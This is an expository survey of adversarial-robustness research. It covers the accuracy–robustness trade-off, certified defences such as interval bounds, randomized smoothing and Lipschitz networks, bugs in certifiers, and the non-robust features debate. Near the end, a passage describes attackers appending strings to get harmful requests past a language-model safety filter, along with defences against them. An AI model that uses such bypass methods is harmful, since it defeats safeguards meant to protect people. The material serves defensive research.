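Bubeck and colleagues thought computation was the likelier obstacle, and built a task to show that it could be. They hid two well-separated classes in a few randomly chosen directions of high-dimensional Gaussian noise. The averages a learner would normally compute are almost the same for both classes, so they barely help to find those directions. A simple linear classifier can do the task when there is no attacker. A robust classifier also exists, and a modest number of examples contains enough information to identify it, but finding it takes exponentially many steps.

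The proof covers algorithms that learn from averages over the data instead of from individual examples. These include gradient descent, the method used to train almost all neural networks. The proof doesn't cover every algorithm, and nobody has shown that the robust patterns in photographs are hidden in this way. Adversarial training, which uses gradient descent, finds partly robust networks for photographs, but that isn't evidence of how hard the remaining improvement will be.

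Hardness could also help defenders. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) describes a learning task where adversarial examples exist but an attacker with limited computing power can't find them. This too is a constructed example. But attackers with ordinary computers and well-designed methods have generally found adversarial examples for the image classifiers that researchers use.

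### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argued that the two goals can conflict even with unlimited data and computing power. Their example has two equally common classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. One strong feature matches the class most of the time:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p,\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p.\end{cases}$$

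There are also $d$ weak features. Each is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, shifted very slightly towards the correct class, so that its mean is $\eta y$.

With $p=0.95$, $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.03$, a single weak feature has the right sign only about 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 weak features has the same mean, $0.03y$, but its standard deviation is only $1/\sqrt{10{,}000}=0.01$, so the mean is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero. A classifier that uses the average is therefore right 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for one that uses the strong feature.

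An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.06 can shift every weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong class, which changes their mean from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$. The weak features then look exactly as they would for the other class, so the 99.9% classifier is right only 0.1% of the time. The strong feature is either −1 or +1, so a change of 0.06 doesn't hide its value, and the classifier that uses it stays at 95%.

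No clever combination of features avoids the problem. Consider the inputs where the strong feature points to one class and the weak features to the other. Without an attacker, these come up 5% of the time, and the weak features are nearly always right. A classifier with 99% accuracy can make mistakes on only 1% of all inputs, so it can side with the strong feature in at most a fifth of these conflicts. With an attacker, conflicts come up 95% of the time and the strong feature is the one that is right. The classifier still sides with it in at most a fifth of them, so its robust accuracy is at most $0.95 \times 0.2 = 19\%$. In general, a classifier with accuracy $1-\delta$ has a robust accuracy of at most

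$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

At 96% accuracy the limit is 76%, and it falls to zero as accuracy approaches 100%.

The example assumes its conclusion to some extent. The only feature that the attacker can't disguise is wrong 5% of the time, so no classifier could be both robust and more than 95% accurate. If that feature were always right, the conflict between robustness and accuracy would disappear. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledged that they had assumed it was sometimes wrong. They proved that a conflict can exist, but whether it exists for photographs depends on whether photographs contain cues that are both reliable and hard to disguise.

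Early measurements suggested that accuracy and robustness might conflict. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compares 18 ImageNet networks and reports that the more accurate ones were generally easier to fool. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could improve clean accuracy when there were few training images, but lowered it when there were many.

### Is there a counterexample?

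People can usually recognize a cat after an attacker has changed every pixel value by 8/255. Bubeck and colleagues counted this as evidence that robust classifiers exist. It is probably the best evidence there is, but it isn't conclusive. Nobody can compute gradients for a human brain, so people have mostly faced attacks designed for networks. People are also less accurate than networks on some image tests. Tsipras and colleagues suggested this might be because networks use fragile cues that people ignore, in which case human vision would be an example of the trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

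Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how far each picture in four standard data sets was from the nearest picture with a different label. The closest such pair among CIFAR-10's training images had an L-infinity distance of 0.212, almost seven times the usual perturbation limit of 0.031. They found similar results in the other data sets after removing a few duplicates and very noisy pictures.

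They then proved that separated classes allow a perfect classifier. If images from different classes are always at least $2r$ apart, a classifier can assign each input to the class that contains the nearest possible image. An attacker who moves a cat picture by less than $r$ leaves it less than $r$ from the cats and more than $r$ from everything else, so the classifier still labels it "cat". Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, had used the distances between classes to calculate the lowest error any classifier could achieve under attack. According to Yang and colleagues, this minimum is zero on standard data sets at the usual attack budgets.

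These results show that the benchmark images don't force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. They show less about photographs in general, because a perfect classifier has to classify every possible cat picture correctly, not just the 5,000 in a training set. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that their measurements covered only the images they had.

The toy data of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test. With 10,000 noisy features, any two examples from opposite classes will almost certainly differ by more than 3 in at least one feature, which is 50 times the attacker's budget of 0.06. Yet no classifier for that data can be both accurate and robust, so a large distance between samples can't rule out a trade-off.

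A perfectly robust classifier would also disagree with people about some attacked CIFAR-10 pictures. Some attacks within the usual budget change what a picture shows, and the classifier would have to keep giving the original label.

Yang and colleagues are more convincing about where existing methods fail. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was about 50 percentage points more accurate on attacked training images than on attacked test images. Adding dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, raised their best robust accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3% without lowering clean accuracy. At least some of the loss in accuracy therefore came from the training methods.

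### How much accuracy do robust models lose?

Bunzel measured the loss by comparing 186 robust models with undefended ones, matching all but two of the robust models to a network of the same or a similar design.

| Test | Robust models | Average loss, all matches | Average loss, exact matches only | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 budget 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 points | 4.0 points | 9 |
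| CIFAR-10, L-infinity budget 8/255 | 98 | 7.6 points | 7.9 points | 41 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity budget 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 points | 8.5 points | 30 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity budget 8/255 | 38 | 17.5 points | 14.0 points | 10 |

Of the 184 matches, 94 are approximate, because nobody had published a clean accuracy for an undefended network of exactly the same design. Bunzel used a related network instead, often a much smaller one. This matters most for CIFAR-100, where 28 of the 38 matches are approximate and excluding them lowers the average loss by 3.5 points. All the ImageNet matches are exact.

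These averages include old models, so they overstate how much clean accuracy robust models lose today. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models under the L-infinity budget average 93.7% on clean images, compared with 87.5% for all 98. But some comparisons understate the loss, because many robust models trained on extra data that the matched networks didn't have. The ten most robust models still trail the best undefended classifier of any design by 5.9 points on CIFAR-10, 13.1 on ImageNet and 21.2 on CIFAR-100.

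Bunzel's figures confirm that making models more robust lowers their clean accuracy in practice, but they don't show that this is unavoidable. Clean and robust accuracy have often risen together, as they did when Wu and colleagues added synthetic images. That could not have happened if the trade-off were fixed, though a smaller trade-off could remain after researchers fix the shortcomings of current training.

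The theorists of 2018 were right that more data would help and that robust models would be less accurate in practice. Nobody has proved that robustness is impossible for natural images, that it is too hard to compute, or that it must always reduce accuracy. Any such proof would need a mathematical description of natural images, and no one has a complete one.

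## Did certified defences end the cycle of attack and defence?

Proving something about one network and one image is much easier, because the weights and pixel values are fixed numbers. Either some change to the image within the budget alters the network's output or none does. Certified defences try to prove, one image at a time, that no such change exists. Such a proof also covers attacks within the budget that nobody has invented yet.

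Attacks can miss adversarial examples even on small networks. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example using a picture of a handwritten 8. The network still classified the picture as an 8 after an attack with 200 steps of PGD from ten random starting points, but an exhaustive search within the same perturbation limit found a version that it classified as a 2.

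Exhaustive search is rarely practical. Most networks of the time used ReLUs, units that pass on a positive value unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. An exact check may have to consider every combination of units being on or off, and each extra unit doubles the number of combinations. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang noted in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) that exact methods could take hours for a single image, even on networks with a few hundred hidden units. Researchers therefore looked for faster methods of proof that sometimes fail to certify a safe image but never certify an unsafe one.

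### Bounding the network layer by layer

The simplest method is interval bound propagation. If an attacker may change each pixel value $x$ by up to $\varepsilon$, the changed value lies between $x-\varepsilon$ and $x+\varepsilon$. The method uses these intervals to compute an interval for every unit in the first layer, then the second, and so on up to the class scores. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class, no change within the allowed range can make the network misclassify the image.

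The arithmetic is easy if each interval is written as a midpoint $\mu$ and a half-width $r$. A layer with weights $W$ and constants $b$ turns them into

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ is the same table of weights without the minus signs. A ReLU acts on the two ends of the interval separately. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

Interval arithmetic can fail to certify a safe input because it ignores how units are related. Suppose a network has one input $x$ between 0.4 and 0.6 and two hidden units, $a$ and $b$, that both compute $2x$. Suppose also that the correct class leads its rival by $0.1 + a - b$. The hidden units always cancel, so the lead is 0.1 whatever the attacker does. Interval arithmetic lets each unit range from 0.8 to 1.2 independently, so it puts the smallest possible lead at $0.1+0.8-1.2=-0.3$ and fails to certify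 the input. In a deep network, this looseness in the bounds builds up from layer to layer.

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, kept track of more of these relationships. Take a ReLU whose input $\hat z$ lies between a negative number $\ell$ and a positive number $u$. They replaced the exact rule for its output $z$ with three looser conditions:

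$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge \hat z, \qquad z \le \frac{u(\hat z-\ell)}{u-\ell}.$$

The linear constraints that replace each ReLU describe a triangle containing the ReLU's true bent line and some points the network can never reach. Finding the worst case then becomes a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem. If the worst case doesn't change the network's answer even with the unreachable points included, no allowed change to the image can change it. Wong and Kolter avoided solving the program by using a single modified backward pass to compute a valid bound on its solution.

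Raghunathan and colleagues used a different relaxation for networks with one hidden layer, and explained why it helps to train a network on a certified bound. Adversarial training reduces the loss on the worst change that the attack finds, which may not be the worst change there is. Training can therefore lower the measured loss by making the attack fail, without making the network more robust, which is how gradient masking can arise. A certified bound is never below the true worst-case loss, so training can't make the bound small while the true worst-case loss stays large.

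The first results were for handwritten digits, against attacks that could change each pixel by up to 0.1. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that no such attack could push their network's error above 35%. Wong and Kolter lowered that limit to 5.82%, for a network with 1.80% error on clean images. PGD raised this network's error to only 4.11%, so its true worst-case error lies between 4.11% and 5.82%. A network of the same design with ordinary training had an error of 81.68% under the same attack.

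Training a digit network with Wong and Kolter's method took about five hours on one graphics processor, between a hundred and a thousand times as much computation as ordinary training. Wong and Kolter called ImageNet "completely infeasible". The method could also make a network much less accurate. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, the error rate on unaltered images rose from 9.36% to 21.73%.

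In 2018 Gowal and colleagues got better results from the cruder interval method. On digits with a budget of 0.3, they cut the best proven error from 19.32% to 8.05%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they cut it from 78.22% to 67.96%, a certified accuracy of about 32%. Interval bounds are usually far too loose for a network trained without them, but training on the bounds changes the network's weights until the bounds become fairly tight. This training is delicate, and Gowal and colleagues had to start with a budget of zero and raise it slowly. Because the bounds took so little compute, they could also use larger networks and try many more settings.

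Training with tighter bounds can produce worse networks, even though tighter bounds are better for checking a finished network. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) attributes this to the loss function, which many tighter relaxations make discontinuous or too sensitive to small changes in the weights. Gradient descent handles such a loss badly.

Networks certified in this way are still small. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses a seven-layer network. Its most complex data set is TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, on which it allows perturbations of up to 1/255.

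### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing classifies many copies of an image, each with random noise added, and derives a guarantee from how consistent the answers are. It does not require analysing the network itself. Lecuyer and colleagues used it to build the first certified classifier for ImageNet in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018). In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the largest guarantee that the consistency of the answers can support.

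The method starts with any classifier $f$ and builds a smoothed classifier $g$, which answers with the class that $f$ gives most often under noise:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \Pr\big[f(x+\eta)=c\big], \qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

The noise $\eta$ is Gaussian, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every pixel value. If $f$ gives the top class with a probability of at least $p$, and $p$ is more than one half, then $g$ keeps the same answer for every L2 change shorter than

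$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

As before, $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and an attacker who changes the image moves the whole cloud by the same amount. If that move is short compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so most of the votes stay the same. The worst case is a classifier with a flat boundary perpendicular to the attacker's move. With $p=0.9$, that boundary lies 1.28 standard deviations from the centre of the cloud, so the attacker has to move the cloud that far before half the votes fall on the other side. Cohen and colleagues proved that no other classifier with the same $p$ is easier to fool, so the guarantee needs no assumptions about $f$.

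Nobody can calculate $p$ exactly for a neural network, so it has to come from sampling. Cohen and colleagues classified 100 noisy copies to pick out the likely winner and then 100,000 fresh ones to estimate its share of the vote. Suppose $\sigma=0.5$ and about 90,300 of the 100,000 copies come out as "cat". After allowing for sampling error, one can be 99.9% confident that $p$ is at least 0.9. The certified radius is then

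$$R = 0.5 \times 1.28 \approx 0.64 .$$

This radius of 0.64 is more than the usual L2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, but it offers much less protection against L-infinity attacks. An attacker who changes all 3,072 values by the same amount makes an L2 change about 55.4 times that amount. A radius of 0.64 therefore covers changes of only $0.64/55.4\approx0.0116$ per value, or about 3/255, while the usual L-infinity budget is 8/255. Covering 8/255 takes a radius of 1.74, and with the same noise, $f$ would have to be right on all but about one in 4,000 noisy copies to reach it.

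### What sampling costs

Sampling also puts a ceiling on the radius. Even if all $n$ copies get the same answer, the true probability might be slightly below 1. With a permitted failure rate of $\alpha$, the most one can conclude is that $p$ is at least $\alpha^{1/n}$, so the largest possible radius is

$$R_{\max}=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\alpha^{1/n}\big).$$

For $\sigma=0.5$ and $\alpha=0.001$, this radius is 1.23 with 1,000 copies, 1.91 with 100,000 and 2.17 with a million. Going from 100,000 copies to a million takes ten times as much work but increases the radius by only 14%. Certifying the full 8/255 would take at least 27,000 copies, even for a classifier that never made a mistake.

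More noise increases the largest radius that can be certified but makes images harder to recognize. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, using a noise level that left 67% clean accuracy. At a radius of 3.0, they needed four times as much noise, which lowered clean accuracy to 44%, and they certified only 12% of images.

Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds, so Cohen and colleagues tested only 500. Classifying an image without a certificate requires far fewer noisy copies of the image, and took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies. But with so few copies, the system declined to answer for 12% of images because the vote was too close. Cohen and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could cause this by altering an image until the vote is nearly tied.

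The method in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) ran on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap hobbyist computer, with up to 10,000 samples. Faster methods make smoothing more practical, but the noisy pictures are no easier to recognize.

### Why many pixels make L-infinity guarantees hard

Cohen and colleagues showed that, for Gaussian noise, a better proof cannot avoid the poor conversion from L2 to L-infinity unless it uses information about $f$ beyond its votes. For any change longer than $R$, they could construct a classifier with the same vote shares whose smoothed answer changes.

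Other kinds of noise don't help much either. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) shows that for a wide range of noise distributions, the largest L-infinity radius that smoothing can certify shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of pixel values. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later attempts to certify regions of other shapes by changing the noise.

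The barrier is severe for large pictures. An ImageNet picture 224 pixels square has 150,528 values, so certifying robustness to the usual budget of 4/255 per value would require an L2 radius of about 6.1, twice the largest radius for which Cohen and colleagues reported a result. Large pictures partly offset this problem because they remain recognizable under heavier noise than small ones, which allows a larger $\sigma$ and hence a larger radius.

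These results limit what smoothing can prove from votes alone. They don't show that robust classifiers are impossible, which is a separate question.

### How far has certified accuracy come?

Smoothing needs a classifier that works on very noisy images, and diffusion models suit this well because they learn to remove Gaussian noise. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) put an existing diffusion model in front of an existing classifier and smoothed the combination, without retraining either. Certified accuracy on ImageNet at an L2 radius of 0.5 reached 71%, up from 49% in 2019. Another 2022 method, DensePure, runs the denoising several times for each noisy copy and takes a vote, which requires more computation.

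PixelDefend, one of the defences that attackers broke in 2018, also used a generative model to repair images, but it relied on the repair itself to defeat attacks. In smoothing, finding a weakness in the denoiser does not help an attacker within the certified radius, because the proof holds however the denoiser and classifier behave.

By May 2026, diffusion models still led the ImageNet comparison in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026), but the paper's own method was 9 to 12 times faster. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 32.7% on ImageNet at a radius of 1.5 and 44.3% on CIFAR-10 at 0.75, which are the best results among the methods it compares but not necessarily the best overall.

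Researchers have also built networks whose sensitivity they know in advance. The Lipschitz constant $L$ of a network is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. If the top score leads the runner-up by $m$, no L2 change shorter than

$$\frac{m}{L\sqrt2}$$

can alter the answer. The $\sqrt2$ is there because an attacker can lower one score while raising the other. Running the network once gives $m$, so the certificate is almost free, and it is a certainty instead of a 99.9% probability.

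Multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives a safe value for $L$. For an ordinary network, the product is usually so large that the certified radius is almost zero. Developers therefore design each layer so that its constant is at most 1, and train the network to give the correct class a large lead. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares two networks on the same CIFAR-10 picture. The ordinary network gave the correct class a lead of 10.2, but a change of length 0.07 erased it. The constrained network had a certified radius of 0.24.

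These networks have improved steadily. In the CIFAR-10 comparison in *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), the best 2021 method certified 62.6% of test images at an L2 budget of 36/255. LipNeXt certifies 73.2%, or 81.7% with a larger network and synthetic training images. Extra data helps here, as it does in adversarial training. Brau and colleagues report that doubling the training set added about five points of certified accuracy in one set of CIFAR-10 experiments.

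The budget of 36/255 is an L2 length of 0.14, less than a third of the usual L2 budget. It isn't directly comparable to 8/255, which limits the change to each value separately. Spread evenly over the picture, 36/255 allows a change of less than one brightness level per value. At 108/255, still a little below the usual L2 budget, the best LipNeXt network has a certified accuracy of 55.8%.

| Test and budget | Earlier certified accuracy | Later certified accuracy |
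|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 32%, interval bounds, 2018 | about 40%, Lipschitz-bounded network, 2022 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 36/255 | 62.6%, Lipschitz-bounded network, 2021 | 81.7%, same approach with synthetic images, 2026 |
| ImageNet, L2 0.5 | 49%, smoothing, 2019 | 71%, smoothing with a diffusion model, 2022 |
| ImageNet, L2 1.0, without sampling | 14.2%, Lipschitz-bounded network, 2023 | 22.4%, same approach with two billion parameters, 2026 |

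On ImageNet, guarantees that don't depend on sampling still require large networks and sacrifice accuracy. Hu and colleagues' two-billion-parameter network certifies 22.4% of images at a radius of 1.0, with 41.0% clean accuracy. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues had already certified 37% at that radius, with 57% clean accuracy, using randomized smoothing, which relies on sampling. Hu and colleagues argue that a guarantee with even a 0.1% chance of being wrong is unsuitable for security. That seems too strict for most purposes, since few parts of a real system are that reliable. Their objection to the amount of computation is stronger, because smoothing needs thousands of passes through the network for each certificate and their method needs one.

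The CIFAR-10 result at 8/255 matters most for comparison with adversarial training. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) reports a certified accuracy of about 40% on this test, using a Lipschitz-bounded network designed for L-infinity changes. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (February 2026) still called Lipschitz-based methods the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" there. The best adversarially trained networks keep about 74% accuracy under attack. The difference shows how much measured performance a developer gives up to get a guarantee, but it doesn't measure how many proofs are missing for any one network, because the two figures come from different networks.

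Tools for checking trained networks have improved as well. Since 2020, research teams have entered them in an annual contest, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, where each tool must prove or refute a list of properties within a time limit. The tool α,β-CROWN won every year from 2021 to 2024. It first computes quick bounds on the network's output, then splits the problem into cases if those bounds are too loose. Better tools can certify more of the images that were already safe, but they don't make the network itself more robust.

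### Can a certificate be wrong?

The theorems assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. The software that issues certificates can also contain bugs. Tobler, Syeda and Murray, in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* (2025), found flaws in widely used code for Lipschitz-based certificates. Brau and colleagues describe a demonstration in which the code certified a network on 98.42% of handwritten digits at an L2 budget of 1.58, but attacks within that budget succeeded more often than the certificates allowed.

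Another weakness is that many programs can underestimate the Lipschitz constant $L$. They usually use power iteration, which approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives an estimate that is too small. Dividing by this estimate then gives a certified radius larger than the true constant justifies. Methods that approach the constant from above avoid this.

These problems may be rare in normal use. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) trained several networks with the same widely used software and found that the software's estimates closely matched results from a sound calculation. Still, a developer who relies on a certificate has to trust the program that produced it as well as the theorem behind it. Errors in a certifier, like errors in an attack, make the defence look better than it is. But researchers can prove a certifier correct,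 as Tobler and colleagues did with theirs.

### Where do people use certification?

Exact verification works best on small networks with a few meaningful inputs. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) tested its method on experimental networks for avoiding collisions between unmanned aircraft. Each had 300 hidden units and five inputs, such as the distance and angle to the other aircraft. The team could check properties like "if the other aircraft is far away, don't order a sharp turn" for every input in a realistic range. Engineers can write down useful properties to prove for these networks because they know which combinations of distance and angle are dangerous. For photographs, they can only specify small changes in pixel values.

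Most published applications to images are demonstrations. Researchers have certified networks that outline organs in medical scans, and the 2026 smoothing method with attention certified 61.9% of chest X-rays at an L2 radius of 0.5. Full verification of a large network is still too slow for systems that must respond in real time, as is smoothing with 100,000 copies on most hardware. Lipschitz-bounded networks are fast enough, but their lower accuracy is a serious drawback in a product that may rarely face an attacker.

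Language models are even harder to certify. Their attention layers, which set how much each word influences the others, have no finite Lipschitz constant in their standard form. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer, the type of network behind these models, certified at radii comparable to those of other image networks. Pixel budgets don't apply to text, so one 2025 method for text classifiers certifies that the answer stays the same after a given number of edits.

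*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) offers a guarantee closer to what a chatbot needs. It concerns attackers who try to get a harmful request past a safety filter by adding a string of characters to the end. The method deletes the last token (a word or part of a word), then the last two, and so on up to a set limit, and runs the filter on every version. If the added string is within the limit, one of these versions is the original request, so a filter that recognizes the original will always catch the disguised one. The proof is simple and correct, but it doesn't cover an attacker who rewords the request, and each extra token of protection requires another run of the filter.

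*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) adapted the voting idea to language models in a defence called SmoothLLM. The defence makes several copies of a prompt, changes some characters in each at random, and follows the majority of the model's responses. Robey's evidence is mainly the measured success rate of known attacks, the kind of evidence researchers had hoped to replace with proofs.

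### What did the proofs settle?

If a proof is correct and the program follows it, no attack within the budget can change the certified answer. This guarantee separates certified defences from the more than thirty published defences that attackers have broken. In this narrow sense, Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot were right that verification could give defenders a lasting advantage.

A certificate guarantees only that a network's answer is stable. If the network mistakes a cat for a dog, that mistake may also be provably stable, so certified accuracy counts only images that the network classifies correctly. A certificate is still informative in use, when nobody knows the right answer in advance. Wong and Kolter showed that an incoming image that passes the check can't be an altered version, within the budget, of an image that the network would have classified differently. The check therefore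 catches every attack of this kind, but it also raises false alarms, and would raise many at today's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

Attackers can also go outside the budget. Goodfellow and Papernot conceded in 2017 that the regions researchers verify are "somewhat arbitrary". Wong and Kolter, discussing the limits of their own method, mentioned attackers who had fooled face recognition with specially made glasses and others who had only rotated or shifted a picture. Researchers can write a new proof for rotations, because rotation has a simple mathematical description, but they would find it much harder to write one for every object someone might put on their face.

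## Did robustness research show what networks learn, and make them see more as people do?

A certificate can prove that a network's answer is stable without showing how the network reached it. Goodfellow hoped in 2018 that adversarial examples would also help explain how networks reach their answers, because he suspected that classifiers were often right for the wrong reasons. In the most influential account of those reasons, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued that photographs contain faint patterns that people can't make sense of but that are correlated with particular classes. Networks learn these patterns because training rewards anything that improves accuracy, and an attacker only has to change the patterns to fool the network.

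### Robust and non-robust features

For Ilyas and colleagues, a feature is any rule that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. Take a task with two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and rescale each feature $f$ so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct class. It is robust if it still does so after an attacker has changed the image as harmfully as the budget allows:

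$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] > 0, \qquad \text{robust: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0 .$$

In 2018, Tsipras and colleagues built an artificial task that contains both kinds, with one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones. The average of the weak features has a correlation of about 0.95 with the correct class, but an attacker who shifts each of them by 0.06 turns this into −0.95. The same attack lowers the strong feature's correlation only from 0.90 to 0.84. Ordinary training therefore leads a model to rely more on the weak features, and adversarial training shifts it towards the strong one.

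### Training a network on wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues couldn't list the non-robust features in real photographs, so they tested for them indirectly:

1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image they picked a target class. In one version they picked it at random. In the other they always took the next class on the list, so the target for every dog was "frog".
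3. They ran 100 steps of PGD to make the network give the target as its answer, with an L2 budget of 0.5.
4. They saved the altered image with the target class as its label.
5. They trained a new network from scratch on these images alone, and tested it on ordinary images with the correct labels.

They did the same with a simplified ImageNet that has nine broad groups of animals, such as dogs, birds and insects.

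| What the new network trained on | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on ordinary images, simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, next-class labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

To a person, the altered training sets look mislabeled. The next-class version is more surprising, even though its accuracy is lower, because all its visible content is misleading. Pictures of dogs are labeled "frog" and pictures of deer are labeled "dog". A network that learned from the visible content would call a real dog a frog and score close to zero, below the 10% expected from guessing. Instead, the new network learned the faint "dog" pattern that the attack had added to the deer, and then found the same pattern in real dogs.

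Ilyas and colleagues counted how often the new network gave the next class on the list, as it would if it followed the visible content. It did so for only 16.2% of test images. They also repeated the experiment with attacks on an adversarially trained network, whose answers small changes rarely affect. A network trained on those images followed the visible content 65.5% of the time and gave the correct class only 5.8% of the time, so the useful patterns came from attacking an ordinary network.

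Many researchers had thought adversarial examples were aberrations caused by the geometry of high dimensions or by chance patterns in the training sample. Chance patterns wouldn't help a new network classify new photographs, but the network trained on next-class labels scored 44% even on a second CIFAR-10 test set that other researchers collected later.

The result also suggests why attacks transfer between networks, an effect Szegedy and colleagues noticed in 2013. If two networks learn the same faint patterns from the same kind of photographs, changing those patterns will fool both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the next-class set, and the original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned the most from that set.

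They then tried to remove the non-robust features from the data. For each original training image, they took an unrelated one and changed it over 1,000 steps, until it produced nearly the same internal activity in an adversarially trained network as the original did. They gave the result the original's label. Ordinary training on the new images produced a network with 85.4% clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.25 was 48.2%, compared with 4.5% for ordinary training on the original images and 82.5% for adversarial training. Changing only the data made a network partly robust, so the vulnerability can't lie entirely in the network's design or the training method.

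### What the critics found

In August 2019 the online journal Distill published a joint discussion by Engstrom and colleagues, with six comments on the paper and replies to them. Two commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first. Both reproduced the result of the relabelling experiment with their own code, so the argument was about what the result meant.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the attack had added a little visible information. An attack aimed at "plane", for example, might make a picture slightly bluer. Random labels are otherwise unrelated to blueness, so even a weak tint would become a clue. Goh trained a linear classifier on the random-label set using only cues he could prove were robust, and it reached 23.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Part of the success with random labels therefore came from robust features. When trained on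 the next-class set, the same kind of classifier got 6.81%, worse than guessing. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that they had created the next-class set to guard against this problem. The 43.7% accuracy from that set is therefore better evidence for non-robust features than the 63.3% from random labels.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even without an adversarial attack. He trained a network briefly, until it got 63.1% of test images right, and had it label the training set. He kept only the 18,768 images it labelled wrongly, and a new network trained on them got 49.7% of test images right. In another experiment, a network trained on handwritten digits labelled pictures of clothes, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on these pictures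 and their labels classified 91% of real digits correctly. Wallace concluded that wrong labels from a trained network leak information about that network, and that the relabelling experiment was one case of this.

Engstrom and colleagues accepted most of this but thought it supported their view. They argued that the old network leaks the features it uses, and that these features help the new network only if they are useful on real images. I find no flaw in that reply, but Wallace's results still show that the original finding is less specific to adversarial examples than it had seemed.

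The most direct challenge came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, who built adversarial examples that contain no useful pattern. He searched for a change that fools one network $f$ while ten others, $f_1,\dots,f_{10}$, keep giving the correct answer $y$. For a wrong target class $t$, the attack minimises

$$L(f, x', t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x', y),$$

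where $x'$ is the altered image. With the usual L-infinity budget of 8/255, the attack fooled the chosen network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. For ordinary PGD, the second figure was 52.1%. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with these images, the new network got 2.5% of ordinary test images right, compared with 23.7% when he used PGD.

He also made a task in which no useful feature is fragile. Each picture is all black or all white with slight noise, and 10% have the wrong label. A simple rule can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel value. But a network trained on 10,000 of these pictures until it memorised the wrong labels changed its answer on almost every test picture after a change of 0.01. Stopping training early produced a robust network, so the weakness came from overfitting, which is a bug in the ordinary sense.

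Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had meant only to show that fixing bugs would not be enough, and had never meant to rule bugs out. This claim is weaker than their paper's title, but the evidence for it is good. Nobody in the discussion measured what share of an ordinary network's weakness comes from useful patterns.

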